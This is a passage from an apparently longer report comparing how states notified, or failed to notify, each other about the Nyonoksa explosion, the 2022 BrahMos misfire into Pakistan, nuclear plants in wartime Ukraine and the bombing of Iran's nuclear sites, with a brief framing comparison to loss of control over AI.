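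Officials contradicted one another from the start. The Defence Ministry said that no radiation had escaped, while the city administration of Severodvinsk, a port of 183,000 people about 20 kilometres away, reported a brief rise, according to the Norwegian environmental group Bellona. Five days after the explosion, Russia's weather service confirmed that radiation had risen to between four and sixteen times the normal level at six of its eight posts in the city, as DFRLab's *Possible Nuclear Catastrophe in Russia Under Tight Kremlin Control* (2019) reports. Even at sixteen times the normal level, an hour's exposure equals only sixteen ordinary hours, so so short a rise did not endanger the city. The people treating the injured may have faced a greater risk. Videos from Moscow appeared to show ambulances wrapped in protective film.

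On the same day, 13 August, a city spokeswoman said the authorities had advised villagers to leave for two hours the next morning because of "planned military activity". The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reported that the regional governor then denied there was any evacuation, and that the authorities withdrew the advice.

Rosatom said the accident had involved "isotope power sources". That suggests a nuclear battery, which turns the heat of decaying radioactive material into electricity. Researchers at the James Martin Center in California concluded instead that Russia had been testing the Burevestnik, a cruise missile with nuclear propulsion that NATO calls Skyfall. By 26 August, the University of Vienna (2019), which was tracking the accident online, had noted reports of fission products. These pointed to a reactor, because a nuclear battery of the usual kind does not produce fresh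 fission products.

Other countries might have worked this out sooner from Russia's own monitoring stations. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna runs a worldwide network of sensors to detect secret nuclear tests. Seven of its stations that detect radioactive particles are in Russia (Webb 2019, *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns*), and they normally send their data to Vienna automatically.

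Within days of the explosion, the two stations closest to the site, Dubna and Kirov, stopped transmitting. Bilibino and Zalesovo followed on 13 August. Most reports count these four, but the Bulletin adds a fifth, Peleduy. At least one station was sending data again by 20 August, according to the South China Morning Post's *Global network's nuclear sensors in Russia went offline*.

Russian officials first blamed a signal failure. *The Odds of Simultaneous Multiple Independent Detector Failures* (2019), a guest post on Arms Control Wonk, examined how likely that was. If, for illustration, each of the seven stations were out of order on one day in twenty, independently of the others, five or more would be down together on only about one day in 170,000. This calculation does not rule out a shared cause, such as a broken network, which is roughly what Russia claimed. But a network fault would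 have had to begin with the two stations nearest the explosion.

The stations' locations only partly support the suspicion. A simulation published by the CTBTO's head, Lassina Zerbo, showed the plume reaching Zalesovo on 13 August, the day that station stopped sending data. Bilibino, however, is in the far east of Siberia, outside the simulated plume, according to The Moscow Times (2019). Anne Pellegrino of the James Martin Center told DW that the stations had probably kept recording but stopped passing on the results. The best guess is that someone in Russia cut the transmissions on purpose, and cut more of them than necessary.

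The Foreign Ministry then argued instead that Russia had no obligation to share the data, even though it had joined the system. Legally this was a fair point. Russia had ratified the test-ban treaty in 2000, but the treaty has never entered into force because other states have not ratified it, and the network exists to detect nuclear tests rather than accidents. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association, a Washington research group, thought Russia wanted to hide details of a missile engine that did not work, and said this was not a legitimate reason to cut off the data.

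Russia could have made a similar case under the Early Notification Convention. The convention covers reactors "wherever located", which could include a reactor in a missile if it is not treated as part of a nuclear weapon. A military isotope battery fits the convention's list less clearly, so Rosatom's description helped Russia's case, whether or not anyone chose it for that reason. The threshold would have helped Russia with either device, because any material the wind carried the roughly 400 kilometres to Finland would have been far too dilute by then to matter for safety. The Soviet pledge of 1986 on weapons accidents also applied only to those that could affect other countries.

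During the 1986 negotiations, India's expert argued that immediate notice of a weapons accident would not endanger security. At Nyonoksa, a notice giving only the time and place would indeed have done Russia little harm, since the explosion was already in the news. But Russia wanted to keep the nature of the accident secret, and the convention requires even the first message to include it. Specialists identified the weapon anyway, though the secrecy probably kept them from getting measurements of how the engine had failed.

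### The missile that landed in Pakistan

The accident most like a loss of control over AI involved no nuclear material. At around seven in the evening on 9 March 2022, an Indian air force unit near Ambala, 200 kilometres north of New Delhi, launched a BrahMos cruise missile by mistake. The missile crossed into Pakistan, flew about 124 kilometres in 3 minutes and 44 seconds, and crashed at Mian Channu in Punjab, according to The Express Tribune's *BrahMos misadventure*. It damaged some houses but hurt nobody, and it reportedly carried no warhead.

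India said nothing in public for about two days. Pakistan's military spokesman described the intrusion at a press conference on the evening of 10 March, and Pakistan lodged a protest that day. *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan* (Kimball, 2022) reports that India's Defence Ministry acknowledged the launch on 11 March and blamed a "technical malfunction" during routine maintenance. That August the air force dismissed three officers after an inquiry found that they had departed from standard procedures.

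The Indian and Pakistani armies had a hotline between their directors general of military operations. People familiar with the matter told BNN Bloomberg (2022) that India did not use it to report the launch. An article citing unnamed Indian sources claimed that India had informed Pakistan before the press conference. CASS, a Pakistani think tank, replied that no official Indian statement mentions such a message and that Pakistani officials denied receiving one. The Indian claim is weak because its sources are unnamed and it gives no time for the message.

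It is also unclear who in India knew what. The launch crew must have seen the missile leave, but may not have known at once where it was going. Their report had to go up through the air force before anyone could use the army's telephone line. Officers may have delayed it out of fear, or ministers may have wanted the facts before saying anything. These explanations could account for some hours of silence, but not easily for two days.

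None of the agreements between the two countries clearly required a call.

| Agreement | What it requires | Why it did not clearly apply |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear installations, 1988 | Neither side attacks the other's nuclear sites, and they exchange lists every January | The missile was not an attack on a nuclear site |
| Airspace violations, 1991 | Each side investigates accidental violations and informs the other | Its rules concern military aircraft |
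| Missile tests, 2005 | Each side gives advance notice of ballistic missile tests | BrahMos is a cruise missile, and nobody planned the launch |
| Nuclear weapons accidents, 2007 | Each side gives immediate notice of an accident that could cause fallout or nuclear war | The missile carried no nuclear weapon |

The 2007 agreement comes closest to applying, and Pakistan could have argued that it should, because a radar operator cannot see what is inside a missile. Reports disagree on whether BrahMos can carry a nuclear warhead. DW's *India reports 'accidental firing' of missile into Pakistan* calls it nuclear-capable, while The War Zone's *India Admits It Accidentally Fired A Cruise Missile Into Pakistan* suggests this version was not. The drafters tied the duty to notify to what the weapon actually contained, although the other side would decide whether to retaliate based on what it believed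 was inside.

Analysts afterwards called for better safeguards. Two years later, the Stimson Center's *Political Incentives Will Determine the Next India-Pakistan Missile Agreement* still treated a new missile agreement as a future prospect.

### Why Pakistan held back, and what a call would have changed

Unnamed sources told BNN Bloomberg that Pakistan prepared to fire a similar missile at India but stopped because an initial assessment suggested that something was wrong. Pakistan had an interest in appearing both ready and restrained, but the account is plausible. India's government later told a court that the misfire could have led to a "warlike situation", according to The Wire's *Misfired BrahMos Which Landed in Pakistan Could Have Led to Warlike Situation*.

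Pakistan could work out from what its officers saw, without any help from India, that the launch was probably an accident. A single missile had come down far from any obvious target, without a warhead exploding, and no others followed. The two countries were not in a crisis that week, and a state that wanted to start a war would be unlikely to warn its enemy by first firing one harmless missile.

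A prompt call would have mattered in the minutes and hours after the flight, while Pakistan was deciding whether to retaliate. India could have told Pakistan that the missile was unarmed and that no more were coming. It could also have described what it was doing to secure the other launchers, which Pakistan could not observe. A call would not have helped during the flight itself. In under four minutes, the crew would have had to understand the mistake and alert their superiors, who would then have had to reach the right officer in Pakistan.

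If India had called to say the launch was an accident, Pakistan could have checked the claim almost immediately by inspecting the wreck and watching its radar. It would have had reason to check, because an attacker might also call its first missile an accident to delay the response. The call would have revealed few Indian secrets, because Pakistan already had the pieces of the missile.

An early call would also have made India's later explanation more convincing. India admitted the launch only after Pakistan had made the intrusion public, so the admission looked forced. Pakistan demanded a joint investigation and was not satisfied when India punished the officers. Two years later the Indian air force gave a fuller account of the cause, which CISS, another Pakistani think tank, also disputed. The EurAsian Times' *India Fired BrahMos 'On Purpose' To Test Pakistan's Reaction Time* reports the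 suspicion that the launch was deliberate. There is no good evidence for this, but India's two days of silence allowed the suspicion to grow.

Pakistan's restraint depended on that week being calm. In February 2019 India and Pakistan had bombed each other's territory. In May 2025 they fought for four days, and Pakistan's prime minister said afterwards that India had fired BrahMos missiles at Pakistani targets. A stray missile among those would have looked like all the others, so nobody would have stopped to question it. A warning from India would then have been much more useful, but also much harder to believe. The telephone line would probably have worked, since the two directors general spoke by telephone on 10 May to arrange the ceasefire.

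### Warnings that protect the sender

Some warnings between enemies have proved much more durable because the state that sends them is the first to benefit. The US–Soviet *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War*, signed on 30 September 1971, relies on this incentive. A side that launched a missile by accident would have a strong reason to explain, because retaliation would endanger its own cities.

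According to the Federation of American Scientists' summary, the agreement has three main parts. Each government promised to maintain its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, to notify the other immediately of certain incidents, and to give advance notice of some planned missile launches. The incidents that require immediate notice include a possible accidental detonation and unidentified objects on a missile-warning system, if they could create a risk of nuclear war. The state whose weapon is involved must also try to make it harmless or destroy it. The two sides use the hotline between their capitals for urgent messages.

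The rule applies to any incident that the other side might misread as the start of a war, even if it spreads no radioactivity and harms no one. If India and Pakistan had had a rule like this for all missiles, it would have covered the BrahMos launch.

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, permanently staffed offices in Washington and Moscow that exchange notices under their arms treaties. *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) describes how the staff also send messages that no treaty requires and test the line every two hours by contacting their counterparts. An officer with bad news therefore doesn't have to work out whom to call or whether the line works. A 1988 agreement also required the two countries to give advance notice of launches of intercontinental and submarine-launched ballistic missiles.

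Russia used this channel during its war in Ukraine. On 21 November 2024 it fired an Oreshnik, a new intermediate-range ballistic missile that can carry nuclear warheads, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The Russian centre sent Washington a warning thirty minutes before the launch. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, described the warning as automatic, and an American official confirmed that it came through nuclear risk reduction channels, according to Meduza's *Russia pre-notified Washington about missile strike on Dnipro* (2024).

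Peskov said Russia was not required to give this notice, because the 1988 agreement does not cover intermediate-range missiles. He called the message responsible in TASS's *Russia acted responsibly in warning US about Oreshnik missile launch, Kremlin says*, explaining that other states' warning systems track any ballistic missile. The notice also served Russia's own interests, because American satellites would see the launch within moments and Russia did not want anyone in Washington to mistake it for the start of a nuclear attack.

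This is good evidence that a government at war will warn a hostile power. But Russia did not warn Ukraine, the country it was attacking, where people might have used half an hour's notice to reach shelters. Russia was also announcing a planned launch, so it had no mistake to admit and officials could prepare the text in advance.

India and Pakistan have continued to exchange nuclear information directly despite being enemies. Their 1988 agreement, in force since January 1991, bars each from attacking the other's nuclear installations. Every 1 January since 1992, they have given each other a list of these sites and their locations. The 2026 exchange was the 35th in a row, according to News On AIR's *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations under agreement* (2026). It took place less than eight months after the fighting of May 2025, while relations were still in what Rediff's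 *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations* (2026) called a "deep freeze".

The lists give away little that would help an enemy bomb nuclear sites, because each government decides what to include and the other probably knows the main sites from satellite pictures anyway. In return, each government gets a promise that the other will not bomb them. Diplomats hand over the lists simultaneously in New Delhi and Islamabad, so neither government has to go first. The fixed date also helps keep the exchange going, because continuing needs no new decision and stopping would be a visible political act.

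Accidents are unscheduled, and only the side responsible has something to admit. India had as strong an interest in preventing a mistaken military response in March 2022 as Russia had in November 2024. But the Russian centre had a standard procedure for announcing missile launches, while Indian officers who wanted to call Pakistan would have had to improvise one and report their own service's mistake.

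## Ukraine since 2022: reporting from occupied nuclear plants

Russia notified Washington before the Oreshnik launch, but Ukraine got no warning. Since February 2022 the two countries have been fighting around Ukraine's nuclear power plants, where an accident could endanger people on both sides of the front and in several neighbouring countries. Russia and Ukraine are both parties to the Early Notification Convention. Russian troops held Chernobyl for five weeks in 2022 and have occupied the Zaporizhzhia plant, the largest in Europe, since March of that year. No army had ever occupied a working nuclear power plant before, according to a 2025 report by DiXi Group, a Ukrainian think tank, and its Ukrainian and South African partners.

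### Does the convention survive a war?

The convention has no clause on armed conflict. Two centuries ago, a treaty without one would probably have lapsed between states at war, because lawyers assumed that war ended treaties between enemies. A British court held in 1817 that treaty obligations are "dissipated by the first hostility".

The main modern text is *Draft articles on the effects of armed conflicts on treaties, with commentaries* (2011), by the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts. Under Article 3, an armed conflict does not automatically end or suspend a treaty between the enemies, or between one of them and a neutral state. Whether a treaty continues depends first on what it says about war, then on the ordinary rules of interpretation. If those give no answer, lawyers look at the treaty's subject, purpose and number of parties, and at the scale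 and length of the war.

An annex lists twelve kinds of treaty whose subject implies that they continue in wartime, at least in part. The Early Notification Convention could count as a treaty protecting the environment, or as a multilateral "law-making" treaty, which sets general rules for its parties' future conduct. But the list creates only a presumption, which a state can rebut. The commentary notes that states have never agreed that all environmental treaties apply in wartime. It also quotes 1948 letters in which the American and British governments said that the Second World War had interrupted technical treaties between enemies. The American government added that these treaties had stayed in force between each belligerent and the neutrals.

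Under that older view, Russia and Ukraine would not have to warn each other, but each would still have to warn Poland, Romania and any other neutral party that a release might affect. In practice this would make little difference, because the IAEA passes every notification on to all parties, including the enemy.

The draft articles give the victim of an attack more freedom than the attacker. A state defending itself may suspend a treaty as far as the treaty is incompatible with its defence. Ukraine could perhaps use this to withhold details that would help Russian gunners, but a bare warning of a radioactive release would hardly hamper its army. An aggressor may not suspend a treaty if the suspension would benefit it. However, the commentary leaves the decision about who the aggressor is mainly to the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto. Under Article 10, a state that suspends a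 treaty is still bound by any duty it has independently of that treaty. The duty to warn from the Corfu Channel case would be one such duty, though a weaker one in war.

None of this is binding. Zrilič (2022), in *Armed Conflicts and the Law of Treaties*, writes that governments have criticised the draft articles, especially the list in the annex, and shown little interest in turning them into a convention. An international tribunal first applied them in 2020, in a Turkish company's claim over cement factories in Syria. The articles require a state to give notice if it wants to suspend a treaty, but Zrilič doubts that customary law does, so a government could claim afterwards that the war had suspended its duty, even if it had never said so.

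That would be a weak defence for either country. Zrilič found that no state had invoked the doctrine in the Russia–Ukraine war by 2022, and neither side is known to have declared the Early Notification Convention suspended since. Under the draft articles, a state that behaves as if a treaty still applies can lose the right to suspend it. The University of Oregon's entry *Agreement between the government of the Russian Federation and the Cabinet* records a separate Russian–Ukrainian agreement on urgent notification of nuclear accidents. That agreement is more vulnerable to suspension than the convention because no neutral state depends on it.

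### Is a release caused by shelling an accident?

In *Playing with Fire at the Zaporizhzhia Nuclear Power Plant* (2024), Novotná and Handrlica point out that the convention does not distinguish between accidents in peaceful operation and those in armed conflict, and conclude that a release caused by a military attack "undeniably" falls under it. They reject the argument that deliberately shelling a reactor is an attack, which the laws of war cover and the convention does not. A government could argue this because in ordinary speech an accident is something nobody intended.

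They have the better argument, though "undeniably" is too strong when the convention never mentions war. The convention exists to give neighbouring states time to protect people, and they need that time whatever caused the release. It also requires only an assumed cause, so a government can't wait to report until it knows whether a shell was aimed at the plant. Australia's expert had read "accident" almost as broadly in 1986.

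The release threshold excludes far more events than the word "accident" does. A shell that lands next to a reactor creates no duty to notify unless radioactive material escapes or is likely to. A plant that has lost its outside electricity is a harder case, because its pumps then depend on diesel generators. If those fail, the fuel eventually overheats, but a release is unlikely while they are running. One side can therefore correctly say that it has no duty to notify, while the other describes the same event as a near-catastrophe.

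The National Commission for Radiation Protection of Ukraine went further, declaring in an undated statement on the invasion that "a large-scale radiation accident occurred". It alleged a breach of the Early Notification Convention, which it noted that Russia and Belarus had ratified. To show the scale, it compared the amount of radioactive material at sites under Russian control with the amount released at Chernobyl in 1986. But the material at those sites was still inside them, so in the convention's terms the commission was describing a grave danger and not yet an accident.

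### Jurisdiction and control

Normally the state that has legal authority over a plant also runs it. At Zaporizhzhia these are different states. On 5 October 2022 a decree by Vladimir Putin declared the plant Russian state property. Russia handed it to a new company under Rosatom and put it under its own nuclear regulator. A week later the UN General Assembly rejected the annexation of the region by 143 votes to 5, so in the eyes of most governments the plant still belongs to Ukraine. The convention applies to facilities under a state's "jurisdiction or control", which leaves room for three readings:

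| Who must notify | Why | What this would require at Zaporizhzhia |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | It has jurisdiction | Kyiv would report on reactors it cannot enter, using monitors elsewhere and whatever staff and the IAEA pass on |
| Russia | It has control | Moscow would report first, from the plant's own instruments |
| Both | The text says "or" | Each would report what it knows, and the IAEA would receive two accounts |

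Novotná and Handrlica favour the second reading. They think Russia would have to notify first because the state with factual control can gather the information most efficiently. They write from the standpoint of Central Europe, where people downwind would need data from whoever has the instruments. They also think Russia's duty would replace the one Ukraine accepted in a 1998 agreement with Slovakia, since Ukraine cannot report on a place it does not control.

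Ukraine's duty should probably not disappear entirely, because its scientists might detect a release before Moscow admitted one and could at least pass on their measurements. The third reading, with Russia owing most of the information, therefore fits the wording and the purpose best. The International Court of Justice took a similar approach to control in 1971, when it advised that South Africa, which was occupying Namibia illegally, remained answerable for acts there that affected other states.

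Russia would struggle to escape the duty on legal grounds, because it claims jurisdiction over the plant as well as controlling it. The more likely difficulty is that a Russian notification could look like a claim to ownership. A similar problem arose in April 2026, when Russia tried to report on Zaporizhzhia at a review meeting of the Convention on Nuclear Safety, a separate treaty under which states report periodically on their plants. The UK government's *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026) replied that only Ukraine was entitled to do so, and that a report from a state that neither lawfully owns nor regulates a plant is "not credible".

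This rule makes sense for safety reviews, where accepting a report gives its sender some legitimacy and waiting hurts nobody. It would be reckless in an emergency. The IAEA could pass on a Russian warning and add that it still considers the plant Ukrainian.

Novotná and Handrlica conclude that Ukraine could invoke the Assistance Convention even if it was unable to notify anyone. But it could not direct the foreign teams behind Russian lines, a role the convention gives to the state that asks for help.

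### Chernobyl under occupation

On 24 February 2022, the first day of the invasion, Ukraine told the IAEA that unidentified armed forces had taken the Chernobyl site. The last reactor there had shut down in 2000, but the site still held spent fuel, radioactive waste and the ruins of the fourth reactor. The next day Ukraine's regulator reported raised radiation, up to 9.46 microsieverts an hour, and suggested that military vehicles had stirred up contaminated soil. The IAEA called the readings low and within the usual range for the area. Russia's Defence Ministry said that radiation was normal and that its paratroopers were guarding the plant together with Ukrainian guards.

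Then the automatic detectors around the plant stopped sending data. They did not reappear on the IAEA's international map until June, so for most of the occupation nobody outside could check either side's statements. Even the first readings are still in doubt. Scientists who studied them later thought that vehicles could not have raised enough dust to explain them, and Ruben Santamarta, a security researcher, argued in 2023 that someone might have fabricated the data.

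On 9 March the site lost its outside power, and Russia blamed Ukrainian nationalists for damaging the power line. Ukraine told the IAEA the same day, and its foreign minister, Dmytro Kuleba, warned publicly that the reserve generators had fuel for 48 hours, after which radiation leaks would be imminent. The IAEA answered within hours that it saw no critical impact on safety, because the spent fuel was old and lay in enough water to stay cool without pumps. The agency could correct Kuleba's claim without visiting because it already knew what was in the pool.

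The Russian troops left on 31 March, and Ukraine reported this at once too. According to press reports, some of the soldiers had received high doses of radiation after digging in contaminated ground. The IAEA could not confirm this, and only Russia had the medical records. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, took a team to the site on 26 April, two months after its capture.

### The fire at Zaporizhzhia

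Russian forces attacked the Zaporizhzhia plant on the night of 3 to 4 March 2022, while some of its reactors were running. Ukraine informed the IAEA during the fighting. By morning the agency could report that a projectile had set fire to a training building near the reactors, that firefighters had put out the fire and that no radioactive material had escaped. Ukraine's message came faster than Japan's first message about Fukushima, even though the plant was under attack.

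Kuleba had meanwhile written on Twitter that an explosion there would be ten times larger than Chernobyl. Ukraine's ministers were issuing frightening public warnings that night while its regulator sent sober reports to Vienna. Russia's Defence Ministry claimed that Ukrainian saboteurs had fired from the training building and set it alight. Outsiders could check part of this because the plant's security cameras were streaming the battle live on the internet. The footage showed heavy fire from the attacking force at the plant, but it did not establish who started every blaze.

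Two days later, reporting from inside the plant had largely broken down. Ukraine's regulator told the IAEA that the plant's managers now needed a Russian commander's approval for any technical measure, and that the occupiers had cut off some mobile networks and the internet. The Ukrainian government wanted to keep the IAEA informed, but it could no longer rely on hearing from its own engineers.

### What the IAEA's team can see

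In September 2022 Grossi led a mission across the front line to Zaporizhzhia. Some of its members stayed, and the IAEA has kept a small team there ever since. Ukraine's nuclear regulator said the IAEA was the only international organisation working continuously in the occupied territories, according to Euromaidan Press' *IAEA says Ukraine advances nuclear security amid Russia's war* (2024).

The experts walk around the site, measure radiation, check which generators are running and note explosions they hear. They report to IAEA headquarters in Vienna, which publishes the results. By 2026 the IAEA had published its 342nd numbered statement on Ukraine. In May 2023 Grossi presented five principles to the Security Council, which gave the team a standard for judging both armies. The principles included that nobody should attack the plant or attack from it, station heavy weapons there, or endanger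 its outside power supply.

With a team on site, the agency can check whether something happened without relying on either government's account. In April 2024 it reported drone attacks on the plant, including one on a reactor dome, after its experts had seen the damage. Russia accused Ukraine, which denied it. The IAEA did not say who had sent the drones, and it usually does not assign blame for attacks. Its staff need the consent of both armies to cross the front, so it could lose access if it named a culprit. The few nuclear engineers on site can also seldom prove where a drone came from.

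Russia decides what the team may see. In July 2023 President Zelensky said that Russian troops had placed objects resembling explosives on the roofs of some reactor buildings. The experts asked to look, but the occupiers did not let them onto the roofs of units 3 and 4 until 3 August, about a month later. They found no explosives, but they could not establish what had been there in July. Around the turn of 2024 the plant's managers kept the experts out of three reactor halls for two weeks, and they have repeatedly refused them access to parts of the turbine halls. When a cooling tower burned in August 2024, Russia and Ukraine blamed each other, and the team could not establish the cause.

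The team's route to work has also become a dispute about sovereignty. In March 2025 some experts left through Russian-held territory because the usual route across the front was too dangerous. According to Voice of Crimea, Ukraine had not agreed to this and called it a humanitarian evacuation forced by Russian blackmail. That description allowed Ukraine to tolerate the trip without accepting that Russia controlled the border.

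### The shelter and the power lines, 2025

By 2025 the IAEA had experts at Chernobyl as well. At about 01:50 on 14 February that year, they heard an explosion, and Ukrainian staff told them that a drone had hit the New Safe Confinement, the steel arch over the destroyed reactor. The agency announced the strike within hours. Its experts could soon see the hole themselves, and radiation levels stayed normal.

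Zelensky blamed a Russian attack drone, and Ukrainian officials displayed wreckage. The Kremlin's spokesman denied that Russia strikes nuclear sites and suggested a Ukrainian provocation. The IAEA again did not say who was responsible, but the Ukrainian account is much more likely, because Russia was firing drones of this type at Ukraine almost every night. Insulation inside the roof smouldered for about three weeks. That September the IAEA's member states passed a resolution, welcomed by the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Ukraine (2025), that recorded the damage. In December the agency found that the arch could no longer confine radioactive material as designed.

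This was an easy case for a reporting system because Ukraine had both jurisdiction and control, international experts were on site, and Ukraine lost nothing by reporting, since it was blaming Russia.

The power failure that autumn was more dangerous and harder to judge. On 23 September 2025 Zaporizhzhia lost all grid power for the tenth time in the war. The failure lasted a month, whereas earlier ones had lasted hours or a few days. The experts on site knew at once, and Grossi announced it the same day. The experts could also confirm that the diesel generators were working. The reactors had produced no electricity since September 2022, so their fuel needed much less cooling than fuel in a running plant.

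Ukraine accused Russia of cutting the plant off to connect it to the Russian grid. Russia said that Ukrainian shelling had damaged the line and was preventing repairs. The agency negotiated local truces without deciding which account was true. Repair crews began work on 18 October, and power returned five days later. Each army had to accept technical information relayed through Vienna and trust the other to hold its fire temporarily, even though they disagreed about who had caused the damage and who owned the plant.

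### The disputes of 2026

On 20 January 2026 Chernobyl lost its outside power again, after attacks on the Ukrainian grid. Grossi announced the failure that day and attributed it to "military activity", without naming an army.

Kyiv wanted more than neutral wording, and in February it proposed changing the IAEA's statute so that member states could exclude a violator from the agency's governing bodies. The foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, said this was "not about politics, but about credibility, safety and justice", according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine seeks IAEA reform to punish states that weaponize nuclear facilities* (2026). The change is unlikely to happen soon, because it would need a two-thirds majority of the General Conference and then acceptance by two-thirds of all members. Excluding Russia would also give it less reason to let the agency's experts into Zaporizhzhia, where it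 holds the control rooms.

### Compliance or accusation

Ukraine's regulator has mostly reported quickly and soberly, even from plants under attack. This goes beyond what the convention requires, because few if any of these events reached its threshold. But Ukraine has good reason to report damage that it can blame on Russia and that may bring foreign support. A release caused by a Ukrainian weapon would better test whether Ukraine reports accidents when doing so hurts its interests, for instance if a drone aimed at Russian troops near Zaporizhzhia hit the spent fuel stored there. No such release is known to have happened.

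Russia's reporting is closer to accusation. Its officials publicise Ukrainian strikes on the plant and contest the rest. The Russian managers give the IAEA's experts a good deal of routine information, but they know the experts would notice much of it anyway, and they have withheld access at important moments.

Both sides also have a financial reason to dispute the cause of an accident. Under the Vienna Convention on Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage, which Russia and Ukraine have both joined, a plant's operator must pay for the damage from an accident unless armed conflict directly caused that damage. A court could regard either Ukraine's Energoatom or Rosatom's company as the operator of Zaporizhzhia, and that operator would want to show that shelling was the cause rather than poor maintenance.

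An accusation can still work as a warning. If Russia announces that Ukraine has shelled the plant, Romania learns that something has happened there and can ask the IAEA what its experts see. But an occupier makes accusations only when it has an enemy to blame. It has nothing to announce if an exhausted crew makes a mistake or a soldier puts ammunition in the wrong hall.

No large release has yet tested any of this. If one occurred at Zaporizhzhia, the IAEA's experts there would probably alert the agency's headquarters in Vienna within the hour, provided their communications worked and they were free to use them. But neighbouring countries would still depend on the plant's operators, who answer to Moscow, for information about the extent of the damage and the likely course of the release.

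## Iran in 2025 and 2026: reports from a state under attack

Two governments claim the right to report on the Zaporizhzhia plant. Iran's government, by contrast, had undisputed control of its nuclear sites when Israel and the United States bombed them in June 2025 and again in 2026. But the IAEA had no team stationed at Iran's sites, and its inspectors could not visit them during the bombing.

Iran owed the agency information under two treaties. The Early Notification Convention, which probably still applies in war, covers radioactive releases that could affect other countries. Under its safeguards agreement, in force since 1974, Iran must declare how much nuclear material it has, including uranium, and where it is. It must also let inspectors check that none has gone missing, so that other states can be confident it isn't making weapons.

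During both wars the agency wanted to know whether radioactive material was escaping, what the attacks had damaged, and where Iran's enriched uranium was, and Iran did not handle all three questions the same way.

| Subject | What Iran told the IAEA | Who could check |
|---|---|---|
| Radiation safety | That levels outside its sites had not risen | Monitors in neighbouring countries, but only for a large release |
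| Damage by the enemy | That attacks had happened, with few details | Satellites, and Russian staff at one plant |
| Nuclear material | Nothing about where its enriched uranium was after the first attacks | Inspectors, but Iran kept them out |

### The twelve days of June 2025

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025. Iranian officials confirmed that the attack had affected the enrichment plant at Natanz but said that radiation levels had not changed, according to UN News (2025). Three days later, Grossi described "constant communication with Iranian authorities" about the facilities and the radiation around them in *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors*. On 22 June the United States bombed Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. Iran's nuclear regulator again reported no increase in radiation outside the sites, according to the IAEA's *Update on Developments in Iran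 (4)* (2025).

These assurances were plausible, because enrichment plants don't contain the iodine and caesium that build up in a working reactor. They process uranium hexafluoride, which reacts with moisture to form toxic fluorides. The IAEA's *Update on Developments in Iran* (2025) reported contamination inside the Natanz plant but none outside it, and said that breathing protection could keep people in the building safe.

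Other countries could check only part of what Iran reported. Radiation levels in the Gulf region stayed normal, and according to the IAEA's *Update on Developments in Iran (7)* (2025), a monitoring network of 48 countries would have detected a major release from a damaged power reactor. Uranium from a small leak at Natanz would probably have settled long before it reached a foreign monitor, so the agency relied on the Iranian regulator for radiation levels just outside the bombed plants.

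The agency used satellite pictures to assess the damage. It first reported that a building and the power supply at Natanz had been destroyed, and a few days later found signs of direct hits on the underground halls. Grossi thanked Iran for exchanging information, but also asked for regular technical details about the sites. Iran had a military reason to share few of them, because a list of the surviving halls would have shown Israel where to strike again.

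The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent when the attacks began. Inspectors had last verified the uranium a few days before the war. Enrichment raises the share of the isotope that splits most easily, and a weapon needs uranium enriched to about 90 percent. With further enrichment, Iran's stockpile could be enough for as many as ten weapons.

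After the ceasefire on 24 June, Grossi asked to resume inspections. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. The two sides agreed on new procedures in Cairo that September, but Iran declared the agreement terminated on 20 November, the day the agency's board passed another resolution on its nuclear programme. Iran still let inspectors into undamaged sites, but it did not give them access to the damaged ones or submit the reports on them that the safeguards agreement requires.

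In early February 2026 the agency saw regular traffic in satellite images of a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. It asked to inspect the tunnels and a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran answered that both had been "subjected to illegal military attacks", and so was now citing enemy damage as a reason to withhold information about its uranium. The agency couldn't check whether the new plant had been attacked, because Iran had never told it exactly where the plant was.

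### No answer from Tehran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026 and killed its Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. On 2 March Grossi told a special session of the board that the agency's emergency centre was trying to reach the Iranian regulator, "with no response so far" (IAEA, 2026). He had no indication that the attacks had hit any nuclear installation, and monitors in neighbouring countries showed normal radiation levels.

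The same day, Reza Najafi, Iran's ambassador to the agency, told the board that the attackers had targeted Natanz, the Pan-African News Wire (2026) reported. A day later, new satellite pictures supported his account, showing damage to the entrance buildings of the underground plant, according to Kraev (2026) in *IAEA Says Recent Damage Seen To Natanz Entrance Buildings, No Radiological Impact*. Some information was therefore reaching Vienna while the regulator was not responding, though Najafi did not have the technical data that the emergency centre needed.

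The most likely cause of the silence is that the war had widely disrupted communications in Iran, an explanation given in UNN's *IAEA confirms integrity of Iran's nuclear facilities and absence of radiological threat*, which relays an Associated Press report. The regulator's staff may also have left their offices, or waited for permission from a government whose leader had just died. The earliest dated Iranian message from this war in the agency's June report is from 12 March, about an attack on Natanz. The regulator was therefore out of reach for at least two days and at most twelve.

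If the reactor at Bushehr, on the Gulf coast, had lost its cooling in the first days of March 2026, the Iranian government might have wanted to warn Kuwait and Qatar but been unable to reach them, even if its engineers had recognised the danger at once. The contact point that the convention requires is no use without a telephone or internet connection. Foreign governments could not have detected the failure from satellite pictures, which don't show whether cooling pumps are running. A second way to send the warning would have helped, perhaps through an embassy or through Rosatom, which built Bushehr and had several hundred people there.

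Silence in the first days of a war is therefore not proof of concealment. But a government that does want to conceal something can blame its silence on the network, as Russian officials may have done after the Nyonoksa explosion.

### Four strikes near the Bushehr reactor

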